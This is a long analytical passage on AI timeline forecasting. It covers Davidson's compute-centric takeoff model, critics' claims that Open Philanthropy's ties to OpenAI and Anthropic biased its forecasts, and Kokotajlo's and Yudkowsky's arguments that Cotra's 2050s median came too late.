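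The growth report gave no date for AI. It cited two forecasts for 2100 in neighbouring sentences, Cotra's 80% and Davidson's own 20%, and noted that their definitions differed slightly. Its "over 30%" is compatible with a wide range of views between them. Karnofsky had prompted the investigation. It gave Open Philanthropy a reply to anyone who dismissed TAI this century as economically absurd, and that reply holds up whether TAI is likely or merely possible.

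### From 20% of mental work to all of it

Cotra's model assumes that AI has no effect on the pace of AI research until someone trains a transformative system, so chips and algorithms improve at their usual rates until then. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) dropped that assumption. The report circulated as a draft for months, and people later disputed when it had been ready. The research centre GovAI still described it as a draft in March 2023, in *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

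Its basic quantity is *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were more hardware:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Davidson's central estimate was that AGI would need 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He adapted the distribution behind it from Cotra's. He raised the requirement tenfold because he considered AI that can do all mental work a harder target than TAI, although Cotra's growth definition usually implies the opposite. He also cut from 10% to 4% the chance that even the evolution anchor is too low.

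Davidson defined *takeoff* as the time between AI being able to "readily" automate 20% of mental tasks and 100% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could make the switch profitably within a year if they made it a priority. World output was about $100 trillion, of which roughly half went to pay for labour, so AI that could do 20% of these tasks could add around $10 trillion a year. Davidson admitted that the 20% starting point was fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as driverless cars might account for 5%, and by 50% the world might already have been transformed. Takeoff measures what AI could do if firms used it. He expected actual use to spread more slowly, taking perhaps ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to over 95%, provided the AI did what people wanted.

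Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that could do 20% of the work to AI that could do all of it would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute, with anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which makes about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gave a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically", as he put it, a brain ten times as large would be 120 points cleverer, and a network scaled up that far would need only 10 to 100 times the training compute. But this treats intelligence as a single scale. AI could be superhuman at tasks with plentiful data and poor at others, and then it might do 20% of the work long before it could do the rest. Cotra's horizon lengths also imply a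 larger gap. If short-horizon training is enough for the first 20% of tasks and the last ones need months per example, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

The gap of four orders of magnitude is therefore a compromise between arguments for a wider gap and arguments for a narrower one. A wide gap means a long takeoff if everything else stays the same, but it also means an earlier date for AGI.

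### How research speeds up

Davidson first calculated how fast people alone would cross the gap. He assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's value once it could readily automate about 6% of mental tasks. Developers would then triple the share of the world's AI chips used for their largest runs every year until it reached a limit. Total spending on chips would double about every three years. Together with better chips and algorithms, this would raise effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by 0.4 a year once the share of chips reached its limit. At an average of 0.5 a year, crossing the gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

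Davidson made progress in both chips and algorithms depend on research, using a type of model that economists call *semi-endogenous growth*:

efficiency ∝ (all research done so far)^*r*

The exponent *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total stock of research doubles. From past data he estimated about 5 for chips and 1.25 for algorithms, basing the second figure partly on what he called a shaky estimate of how fast spending on software research had grown. Both figures include diminishing returns. The total stock of research has to grow by about 15% for each doubling of chip efficiency and by about 74% for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, so each doubling takes more research than the last. Research therefore has to keep expanding to hold progress steady, and has to expand faster to speed it up.

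A sudden rise in budgets also takes time to have its full effect. Davidson expected yearly spending on chip research to grow by 17% a year after the wake-up, instead of about 5%. Cumulative spending includes decades of earlier work, so it grows much more slowly at first, and its growth would pass 10% a year only after about eight years. The model also assumes that doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their progress, because they duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others.

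Davidson then assumed that AI does some of the research. If it can do half the tasks in a laboratory, the researchers can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it. AI keeps pace on its share, so output at least doubles. If the laboratory can also run far more copies of the AI than it ever had staff, output rises further, until the tasks that still need people limit it. In general, automating a fraction *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, on Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining tasks limit output, by at most the cube of that. The multiplier is between 1.25 and about 2 for 20% automation, between 2 and 8 for 50%, and between 4 and 64 for 75%.

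The complete model gives a smaller speed-up, because some tasks need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Research on algorithms, for example, needs computation for experiments, which can limit how much extra thinking helps. But Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than most work, since there is plenty of code to learn from and AI researchers would automate their own jobs first. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter post with almost the same title as the report, he guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of all mental tasks, it might do 40% of those in AI research and make that research 1.8 times as fast. If it could do only 20% of the AI research tasks, the research would be about 1.3 times as fast.

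Faster research produces better chips and algorithms, which raise effective compute, and more effective compute lets AI take over more of the research. AI also grows the economy, which leaves more money for training runs.

| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, people only | 8 years |
| Full model with extra bottlenecks, people only | about 12 years |
| Full model with automation | about 5 years |
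| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | about 3 years |

The last step adds no new mechanism. When Davidson drew the inputs at random, some draws combined a low requirement for AGI with a wide gap. Those draws implied that AI could already do a noticeable share of the world's work, which was plainly false, so he drew again. Discarding them narrowed the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortened takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened it by roughly another year.

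The model's median takeoff was three years, but takeoff lasted 0.8 years or less in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Davidson's own probabilities, which he described as "massively in flux", had the same median but longer tails, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He had adjusted for sudden jumps in AI progress, which the model can't represent, and for delays in putting AI to work.

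### Why the median moved to 2043

The median year for AI that could readily automate all mental work was 2043. Davidson put the corresponding figure from Cotra's model at 2053. He attributed the difference to more spending on the largest runs, the help researchers get from AI before AGI, and the possibility of getting a weaker model to match a stronger one by running it for longer.

Including help from earlier AI moved the forecast arrival of AI that can do all mental tasks about six years earlier. In Davidson's central case, AI can do 20% of mental tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36. In Cotra's model, human effort sets the pace of progress across those four orders of magnitude. In Davidson's, AI contributes from the start of that range and takes on more of the work as it improves, which makes progress about two and a half times as fast. Both models place the end of the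 range at the same level of effective FLOP, so faster progress means reaching it sooner.

For a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff therefore brings AGI sooner. A wide gap between 20% and 100% means that useful AI appears when the requirement for AGI is still far off, so AI has longer to speed up research. Davidson found that making takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by three years. It is easy to assume the opposite, because people who expect AGI soon often expect a fast takeoff too. Those views are consistent if they also think AGI is easy to build, since that would both shorten takeoff and bring the date forward.

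Extra spending on training was worth about two years. Cotra's budget grew by only 3% a year after it reached her limit, whereas Davidson let spending go on doubling every three years until it approached 1% of world output. The allowance for longer thinking was worth about five years in his central case. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time anyone could train AGI, Davidson calculated, there would be enough computation to run about ten trillion copies of it, so developers could afford a great deal of extra thinking from something less capable. (The three effects add up to more than ten years because they overlap and other changes in the model pushed the date back.)

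| Forecast | Target | By 2036 | Median | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | TAI | about 15% | about 2050 | 78% |
| Davidson, base rates, 2021 | AGI | 8% | after 2100 | 20% |
| Davidson, takeoff model, 2023 | All mental work | over 20% | 2043 | 80–90% |

The first and third rows both depend on Cotra's anchors, so they should not count as two separate findings. When Davidson reran his model with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. The date moved more than it had when he added all the feedback from automation. Anyone who thought Cotra's anchors were far too high would also have thought 2043 was far too late.

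Davidson ranked the inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff, and the requirement for AGI also came first there, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for crowding and the returns to software research. The next three were how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much the remaining human tasks slow research, and how far extra thinking can replace training. Historical data can inform the returns to research, at least roughly, but the two inputs that matter most are guesses about systems nobody has built.

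He also kept one of Cotra's least examined numbers, the assumption that the efficiency of algorithms relevant to AGI doubles every two and a half years. Most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years, and he cited an Epoch AI estimate of ten months for image recognition. He called the slower rate conservative and said a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI two to five years closer. But when he estimated the time from AGI to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, he started from software that was "already doubling roughly once per year" and concluded that the step would probably take less than a year. Cotra may have good reasons for the slower rate, but then it is hard to see why the faster rate should apply as soon as AGI exists.

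The model may also give dates that are too early. It leaves out data and training environments, which might be slow to improve, and it assumes that laboratories put new AI to work at once and that people whose tasks AI takes over move straight to other tasks. Kannegieter, who studied the report and presented the results to Davidson, offered five arguments for a later median, and Davidson encouraged their publication. According to *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI's staff programmed the model, ran the simulations and built a public website where anyone can change the inputs to test their own assumptions.

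### Later work on the feedback loop

Davidson later joined the research organisation Forethought. Its page on his work, *Tom Davidson*, lists papers from 2025 and 2026 that still centre on the feedback loop. The 2023 model gave a date for AGI and the length of takeoff, while the later papers are mostly about how far and how fast AI progress would accelerate once AI does the research. Several focus on software alone.

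Software matters because new algorithms don't need new factories. In the simplest case, the number of chips is fixed, AI does all the research, and crowding doesn't make researchers less productive. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of research brings more than one doubling of efficiency. Davidson's 2023 estimate was 1.25 doublings, but a modest error in the data or a modest effect from crowding could bring the figure down to one or below. He thought at the time that this acceleration was more likely than not after AGI, but warned that researchers might run short of computation for experiments or have to wait months for each new training run.

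Both warnings became papers in 2025: *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in March and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in April. Davidson and Tom Houlden followed them in August with *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* *The Industrial Explosion*, which Davidson wrote with Rose Hadshar, covers the physical side of the economy. In September 2026 he returned to data, the input missing from the 2023 model, in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*.

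## The case that an interested funder makes AI look closer than it is

By 2023 Open Philanthropy's staff had published median dates ranging from 2043 to some time after 2100. Critics who think the funder exaggerates how close AI is have mostly examined its money and friendships rather than those dates.

Their argument, applied to the forecasts, is roughly that a foundation that has made AI risk a priority hires people who already think AI will matter soon. If these people are right, their jobs are important, officials want to hear from them, and the early grants look farsighted, whereas if AI is 60 years away, much of the programme was premature. These incentives could easily affect a forecast like Cotra's, which depends on many judgement calls with little data behind them. Outside critics would normally catch the errors, but many of the people best able to criticise the forecasts were Open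 Philanthropy's grantees or hoped to be, because it supplied more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made the bluntest financial version of this argument in September 2026. He claimed that the donor's shares in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, funded both journalism about "AI doom" and METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (Bass, 2026). He argued that as the shares rose, more money would be available to spread alarm, which would grow "independent of objective facts". Forecasters rely on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, so if Bass were right, the problem would also affect timeline forecasts. *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, a Protos news story about his post, did not verify the claims. It added that METR says it refuses money from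 AI companies, although they let it use their models for free.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took on oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

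Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant depended partly on when transformative AI would arrive. It wrote that the cause would be "disproportionately important" if this happened within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. So the grant would do the most good if AI was near. A later finding that AI was far away would not have proved the grant a mistake, because Open Philanthropy was openly paying for a small chance of a large effect, but it would have weakened one of the stated reasons for making the grant so large. Ben Hoffman, a blogger who criticised the deal at the time, counted it as larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he argued that OpenAI's real gain was endorsement, and that the two organisations were vouching for each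 other.

The same page disclosed the personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two laboratories most worth working with, based largely on its technical advisers' views. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page before it was published.

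These disclosures are unusually frank, and they matter for the forecasts as well as the grant. Karnofsky and Cotra had both drawn on these advisers, so two people who worked at a company trying to build transformative AI helped shape the funder's thinking about when it would arrive.

Open Philanthropy owned no stake in OpenAI, but Moskovitz had another business connection to it. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company Asana in 2016, the year before the grant. By 2023 OpenAI and Asana also shared a director, Adam D'Angelo.

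### The ties to Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. Moskovitz took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Bordelon reported that by October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

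Karnofsky's interest was more direct. He married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He left OpenAI's board in 2021 and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). In between, he left Open Philanthropy and was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. At Anthropic he worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever* reported that each co-founder's stake, including Daniela Amodei's, could be worth $20 billion or more.

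Another Open Philanthropy employee made the same move. In the comments on the announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader asked whether anyone whose judgement could be swayed by equity was right for such a job at all. Another replied that when the evidence about AI risk is this ambiguous, even honourable people are prone to rationalise. In other words, people's interests can influence their judgement more when the evidence is weaker, and the evidence on timelines was very weak.

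Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the stake at about $500 million that November and quoted Tuna as saying the move would let them return any large gain to philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The move ended the couple's personal profit, but if the nonprofit gives its gains away, a higher price for Anthropic still means more money for the causes they favour, including AI safety, so the financial interest has passed from the donors to the programme. Stan (2026) made a similar point about the whole field in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reporting that its next wave of money depended on AI companies' share listings.

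Bass wrote that the stake had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. According to Protos, Forbes put the holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $480 million at the company's $60 billion valuation in early 2025 and $7.7 billion at its $965 billion valuation in May 2026. The growth he described is therefore plausible, but it is an upper limit. His claim that the shares made up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, is weaker. The foundation's latest available tax filing listed $10.1 billion in assets and did not name Anthropic. Even if the foundation held the full $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares on top of that, they would have been a little under half of the total.

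It also isn't clear that Good Ventures holds the shares. Moskovitz said in September 2026 that they were "entirely in our foundation", but in a New York Times article two months later, Levine declined to name the nonprofit. Matrice Jacobine (2026) reposted part of the article in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A donor who wanted only to raise the share price would be unlikely to call for a slowdown on the day of the listing, though the remark probably did him little harm.

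### Politico and the policy fellowships

Bordelon's investigation was mainly about Washington. He found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Some of the fellows worked for the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation. Another, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come directly from OpenAI.

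Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest, given the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought using Horizon looked like an attempt to hide those ties. He wanted full disclosure and compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through an arm's-length foundation.

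Levine replied that Open Philanthropy played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its policy grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. He called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided". Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. But Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

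The fellowships were a small part of the spending. Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and in spring 2023 it gave $15.5 million to RAND, another think tank, for work on AI and biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, controlled how RAND spent that money, and in September he joined Anthropic's new Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's governance. Both institutions said that their funders did not influence their conclusions. In Politico's follow-up article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers said that this network of funded staff was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.

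None of this was about the timeline reports. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that attention to existential danger would draw lawmakers away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Her objection doesn't depend on whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2070. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made a criticism more relevant to the forecasts. He called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and asked what the claims were based on and how likely they were to come true. Cotra and Davidson had tried to answer part of that question by estimating when advanced AI would arrive, which would have to happen before it could cause a catastrophe. But he could fairly object that their answers came from inside the organisation whose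 claims he doubted.

The critics also disagreed with Open Philanthropy about who would gain from regulation. Raji thought that licences for advanced AI would entrench companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine said that the rules would burden those companies and leave smaller ones free, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June. Bordelon reported that many experts disputed Levine's claim, and the critics may well have been right. But even if licensing did help Anthropic, that would give an investor a reason to stress the danger of AI, which does not require claiming that the danger is close.

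Stretton and Skaggs were applying a standard for people who help write laws, under which the appearance of a conflict is enough to object. This makes sense when outsiders can't see what a staff member changed in a draft bill. A forecast with public code and spreadsheets is easier to check, so a conflict of interest is a good reason to go through the numbers, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong or in which direction.

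### Do the forecasts fit the charge?

If the funder's position had pulled its forecasts towards early dates, they would probably be earlier than those of comparable people without the ties. The forecast dates might also have become earlier as the ties grew.

| Year | Ties | Forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky relies on Amodei and two other advisers; Altman leads the investment in Asana | At least 10% for TAI by 2036 |
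| 2017 | $30 million grant to OpenAI; Karnofsky joins its board | – |
| 2020 | Karnofsky still on OpenAI's board | About 15% for TAI by 2036, median about 2050 |
| 2021 | Karnofsky leaves OpenAI's board; Moskovitz invests in Anthropic | 8% for AGI by 2036, median after 2100 |
| 2023 | Muehlhauser on Anthropic's board | Over 20% for AI that can do all mental work by 2036, median 2043 |

The dates of the forecasts don't match the funder's financial ties very well. Karnofsky published his 10% estimate ten months before the OpenAI grant and about five years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Anthropic did not exist when Cotra finished her research in July 2020. Davidson's forecast from base rates, by far the most sceptical of the set, came out in the year of the investment. His forecast of 2043 came after the Anthropic ties were in place, but it also followed two years of rapid progress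 in AI, and changes to the model that anyone can inspect account for the difference from Cotra's date. The documented financial ties also belong to Karnofsky, Moskovitz and people around them, rather than to Cotra or Davidson, who did the forecasting.

The friendships are harder to dismiss because Karnofsky was already close to Amodei when he made his 2016 estimate. People who live together and trust each other hear the same arguments and can easily make the same mistakes. Levine's answer about financial motives doesn't address this, and moving shares into a nonprofit can't fix it. But people who expect AI soon are also more likely to work at AI companies, fund AI safety and make friends who do the same. The ties and the early dates would then appear together even if the ties didn't affect anyone's forecast.

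Several choices in the reports pushed the dates later, even though choices that gave earlier dates would have been easy to defend. Cotra assumed that algorithms for transformative AI would improve more slowly than researchers had measured in image recognition, which made her date about six years later. Davidson kept her slower rate in 2023. Someone looking for an early date would probably have used the measured figures. This is decent evidence against a simple bias towards short timelines, although Cotra's move away from long training horizons made her date earlier.

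Open Philanthropy also probably did not gain from the earliest possible forecast. Much of its money went into building a research field, which can take decades. If transformative AI were five years away, most of that work would come too late. The forecast that best suits such a grantmaker has a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years and most of the probability later, which is close to what Cotra published. But a wide range of other forecasts would have suited it too, so the match is weak evidence that anyone shaped Cotra's forecast to suit the funder.

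For the same reason, this bias would show up more in near-term probabilities than in the median. Cotra's 15% chance by 2036 came almost entirely from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. If she had moved half their combined weight to the medium-horizon anchor, the chance by 2036 would have fallen to roughly 7 or 8%, below Karnofsky's threshold of 10%, while the median would probably have moved by only a few years. Nothing suggests that she chose the weight with the threshold in mind, but the figure that mattered most for the budget depended on a judgement that a modest, innocent bias could have changed.

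Critics can also reply that 2050 was early by the standards of the wider public in 2020, and only looks late to people who work on AI. The researcher who defended Open Philanthropy in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* likewise wrote that the "vast, vast majority of people" had thought AGI was a long way off, and that their actions showed it even more clearly than their stated beliefs. He meant this as praise for the funder, which had acted on the chance of AGI within two decades while most others ignored it. A critic could use the same fact to argue that the funder was the outlier.

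He gave no survey figures, though, and people who do nothing about AI may never have thought about when it will arrive. Superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, are a better comparison, and they generally expected transformative AI later than Open Philanthropy's staff did. Bias among the staff would explain this difference, but so would their having learned something from years of studying AI that generalists had missed. Yudkowsky, whose dispute with Open Philanthropy that discussion covers, thought its 30-year median was far too long. He had spent his career warning about AI, so he had at least as much professional interest as the staff in its being near.

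## The critics within the field who said the 2050s were too late

Two critics who worked on AI risk thought Cotra's median was too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, kept her model but changed its inputs. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, told Open Philanthropy to discard it.

### The same model with a median near 2030

Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He compared her framework to a climate model, and said the alternatives were like drawing a line through past temperatures or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. He thought many people misused the report by averaging its date with one from another method, such as extrapolating economic growth. He wanted everyone to start from the model and adjust it for whatever it left out. For example, someone who expects data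 to be scarcer than computation can raise the requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data gathering.

Kokotajlo praised the structure of Cotra's model, which was also what she had concentrated on. But he thought her distribution for the FLOP needed with 2020 methods was much too high, and he worried that the requirement would fall faster than she assumed. When he changed each input in her spreadsheet to what he believed, he got a median of about 2030. In his own use of the model, he assigned a probability to each order of magnitude of FLOP directly, using the six anchors only to inform his judgement.

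### A trillion times more computation

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (OOMs are orders of magnitude), Kokotajlo tried to make the dispute about the requirement concrete. He asked what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computation, or roughly 10^35 FLOP, which is close to the point where Cotra's distribution reaches 50%.

He then sketched projects that might use up such a budget. One was OmegaStar, a vastly larger version of the StarCraft player AlphaStar. It would talk and play games with billions of people through a chatbot, and one of those games would be to keep them engaged. He cited an estimate that a brain-sized language model could predict the next word as well as a person after about 10^30 FLOP of training, which would leave most of the budget unused. Another project, "Amp(GPT-7)", began with a model of 10^17 parameters trained on 10^17 pieces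 of video, audio and text. Both figures are almost six orders of magnitude above GPT-3's, and together they account for the extra twelve orders of magnitude of computation. An evolutionary search would then look for ways to get better results from the trained model. Other projects used the computation to rerun something like evolution or to run engineering simulations.

The reader had to judge how likely it was that at least one of these projects would be transformative. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo wrote that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough and that Cotra put the chance of this at 50%. He asked a sceptic what would stop all the projects and their easy variants from working.

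Suppose someone is 90% sure that 10^35 FLOP would be enough and spreads that 90% evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude below it. Their median requirement is then about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, which a developer could afford in about 2033 on Cotra's own trends for spending, prices and algorithms. If the requirement also halves every 16 months, as researchers found for AlexNet, the date is about 2031. So a date near Kokotajlo's doesn't need exotic assumptions, but it depends heavily on the even spread. Cotra could have accepted the 90%, put most of it above 10^32 FLOP, and still had a median around 2040 or later.

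One commenter objected that the sketches described in detail what went into each project but not what would come out. The simulation project, for instance, amounted to saying that more computation would presumably help engineers. The commenter also asked why researchers hadn't already tried the evolutionary search from Amp(GPT-7) on GPT-3, at a smaller scale. Kokotajlo conceded that some of the projects were less plausible and would have sounded just as good in earlier decades, and he gave them little weight. His argument therefore rests mainly on the scaled-up language models and game players, and so depends on whether AI would keep improving with scale as it had up to GPT-3. Kokotajlo expected it to. His argument was a strong reason to move Cotra's distribution down for readers who shared that expectation, but it could do little to persuade others.

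### Yudkowsky on the brain as a measure

Yudkowsky argued that Cotra had made the same kind of mistake as earlier forecasters, using a different biological quantity. He wrote his essay as a series of imaginary conversations, and he invented most of the lines he gives to "OpenPhil" and to those forecasters. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used studies of the retina in his 1988 book *Mind Children* to estimate that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and they did in 2008. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec had also concluded that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time, which it did not. In 2001, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2023. Around 2006, someone on the internet added up the computation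 done by all brains before modern humans, got something like 10^43 operations, and decided that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky also listed his own failed forecast, made in 1999, that a self-improving AI would arrive in 2020.

The record of failed forecasts is weaker than Yudkowsky's subtitle, "The Trick That Never Works", implies. In the comments, Paul Christiano pointed out that Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast that AI would transform the world between those dates. Another commenter found a passage in Moravec's book headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. If they were right about Moravec, only Yudkowsky's own forecast had clearly failed by December 2021. Kurzweil's date was still two years away, and the person who had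 said AGI wasn't coming soon had been right so far.

Yudkowsky added that Cotra's median was exactly 30 years away. He cited the writer Charles Platt's generalisation that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years in the future. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, tested this on a set of past predictions. He found that a simple trendline fitted the data poorly and implied that a forecast made in 2020 would put strong AI more than 30 years away. When he dropped all predictions later than 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, the fit looked passable and the median forecast was 25 years away. Forecasters do seem to have a loose tendency to say "a few decades", but this can't show whether 2050 was too early or too late.

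The essay's central argument doesn't depend on this history. Yudkowsky wrote that the date of AGI depends on three quantities: the computation available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation AGI would take at any given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but he thought nobody could graph the other two. He also thought biology was no help, because it shows only what evolution needed with its own very alien methods.

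Yudkowsky illustrated this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use power. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing them by computation only sounds reasonable because people know so little about how either uses it.

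In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) answered that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if, for example, AI improved steadily as it used more power and showed roughly insect-like abilities at insect-like levels of power, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation came much closer to meeting these conditions. This is a good answer to the claim that the two comparisons are equally uninformative, since developers had been getting better AI by using more computation for years. But it doesn't show that the amount needed to match people is anywhere near the brain's. Scott Alexander, reviewing the dispute for Astral Codex Ten, was reassured by Christiano's comparison of natural and human technologies, in which the gap in performance was usually a few orders of magnitude. He suggested adding that to the error bars and moving on. In Cotra's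 model, though, three orders of magnitude shift the forecast by about a decade, so even someone who accepts the anchors could defend either the late 2030s or 2060.

### Whether new methods would arrive first

A forecast based on how much computation today's methods need will be wrong if researchers change methods, and Yudkowsky thought they always had. In 1988, most AI programs, such as those that played chess, were written and run without an enormous separate training phase, so Moravec had no reason to include the training computation that dominates Cotra's estimate. As late as 2007, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine learning contest, averaged the answers of 107 models, because nobody had a standard way to get better results by putting far more computation into one. Yudkowsky expected more such changes. He wrote that if AGI arrived in 2040, its makers would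 have found a method that Open Philanthropy did not know how to use.

Cotra's model does allow for better algorithms. It assumes that the computation needed to reach a given result halves every two to three years, and Yudkowsky tested that rate against the past. He calculated that it implied a team using 2017 methods could have matched GPT-2, released in 2019, with about twice the computation. It also implied that a team using 2006 methods could have built a professional-level Go player with 8 to 16 times as much computation as DeepMind used for AlphaGo. He did not find this credible, since researchers in 2006 could not get deep networks to work at all.

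Cotra replied in the comments under the essay that her definition was more generous than this. To find the requirement for a given year, she imagined a large team of good researchers who spend perhaps two to five years on the problem, inventing things along the way, and can buy all the computation they want. She thought such a team could have matched the GPT models a couple of years early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios. Her definition escapes Yudkowsky's test, but checking the model against the past now requires guessing what an imaginary team would have discovered. Cotra called the definition convoluted and said it was the best she had managed after about ten hours of thought.

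Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, defended the focus on hardware. He thought computation explained more of the progress in AI than human effort did, because the computation used had grown by many orders of magnitude and the effort by only a few. He also argued that much of the progress in software depended on better hardware to experiment with. Christiano offered evidence from computer chess. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a factor of 1,000.

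Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, asked whether any sensible amount of hardware would bring older chess-style search up to AlphaGo's level, or an early chatbot like Eliza up to GPT-3's. Christiano acknowledged that his chess figures have the same problem. If the target is the standard of 2015 instead of 1995, software looks far more important, because the old programs can't reach that level by running on faster machines. Mark Xu suggested that the two views could be reconciled if each method improves with computation up to some point and then stalls, and a new method matters mostly because it can use more computation.

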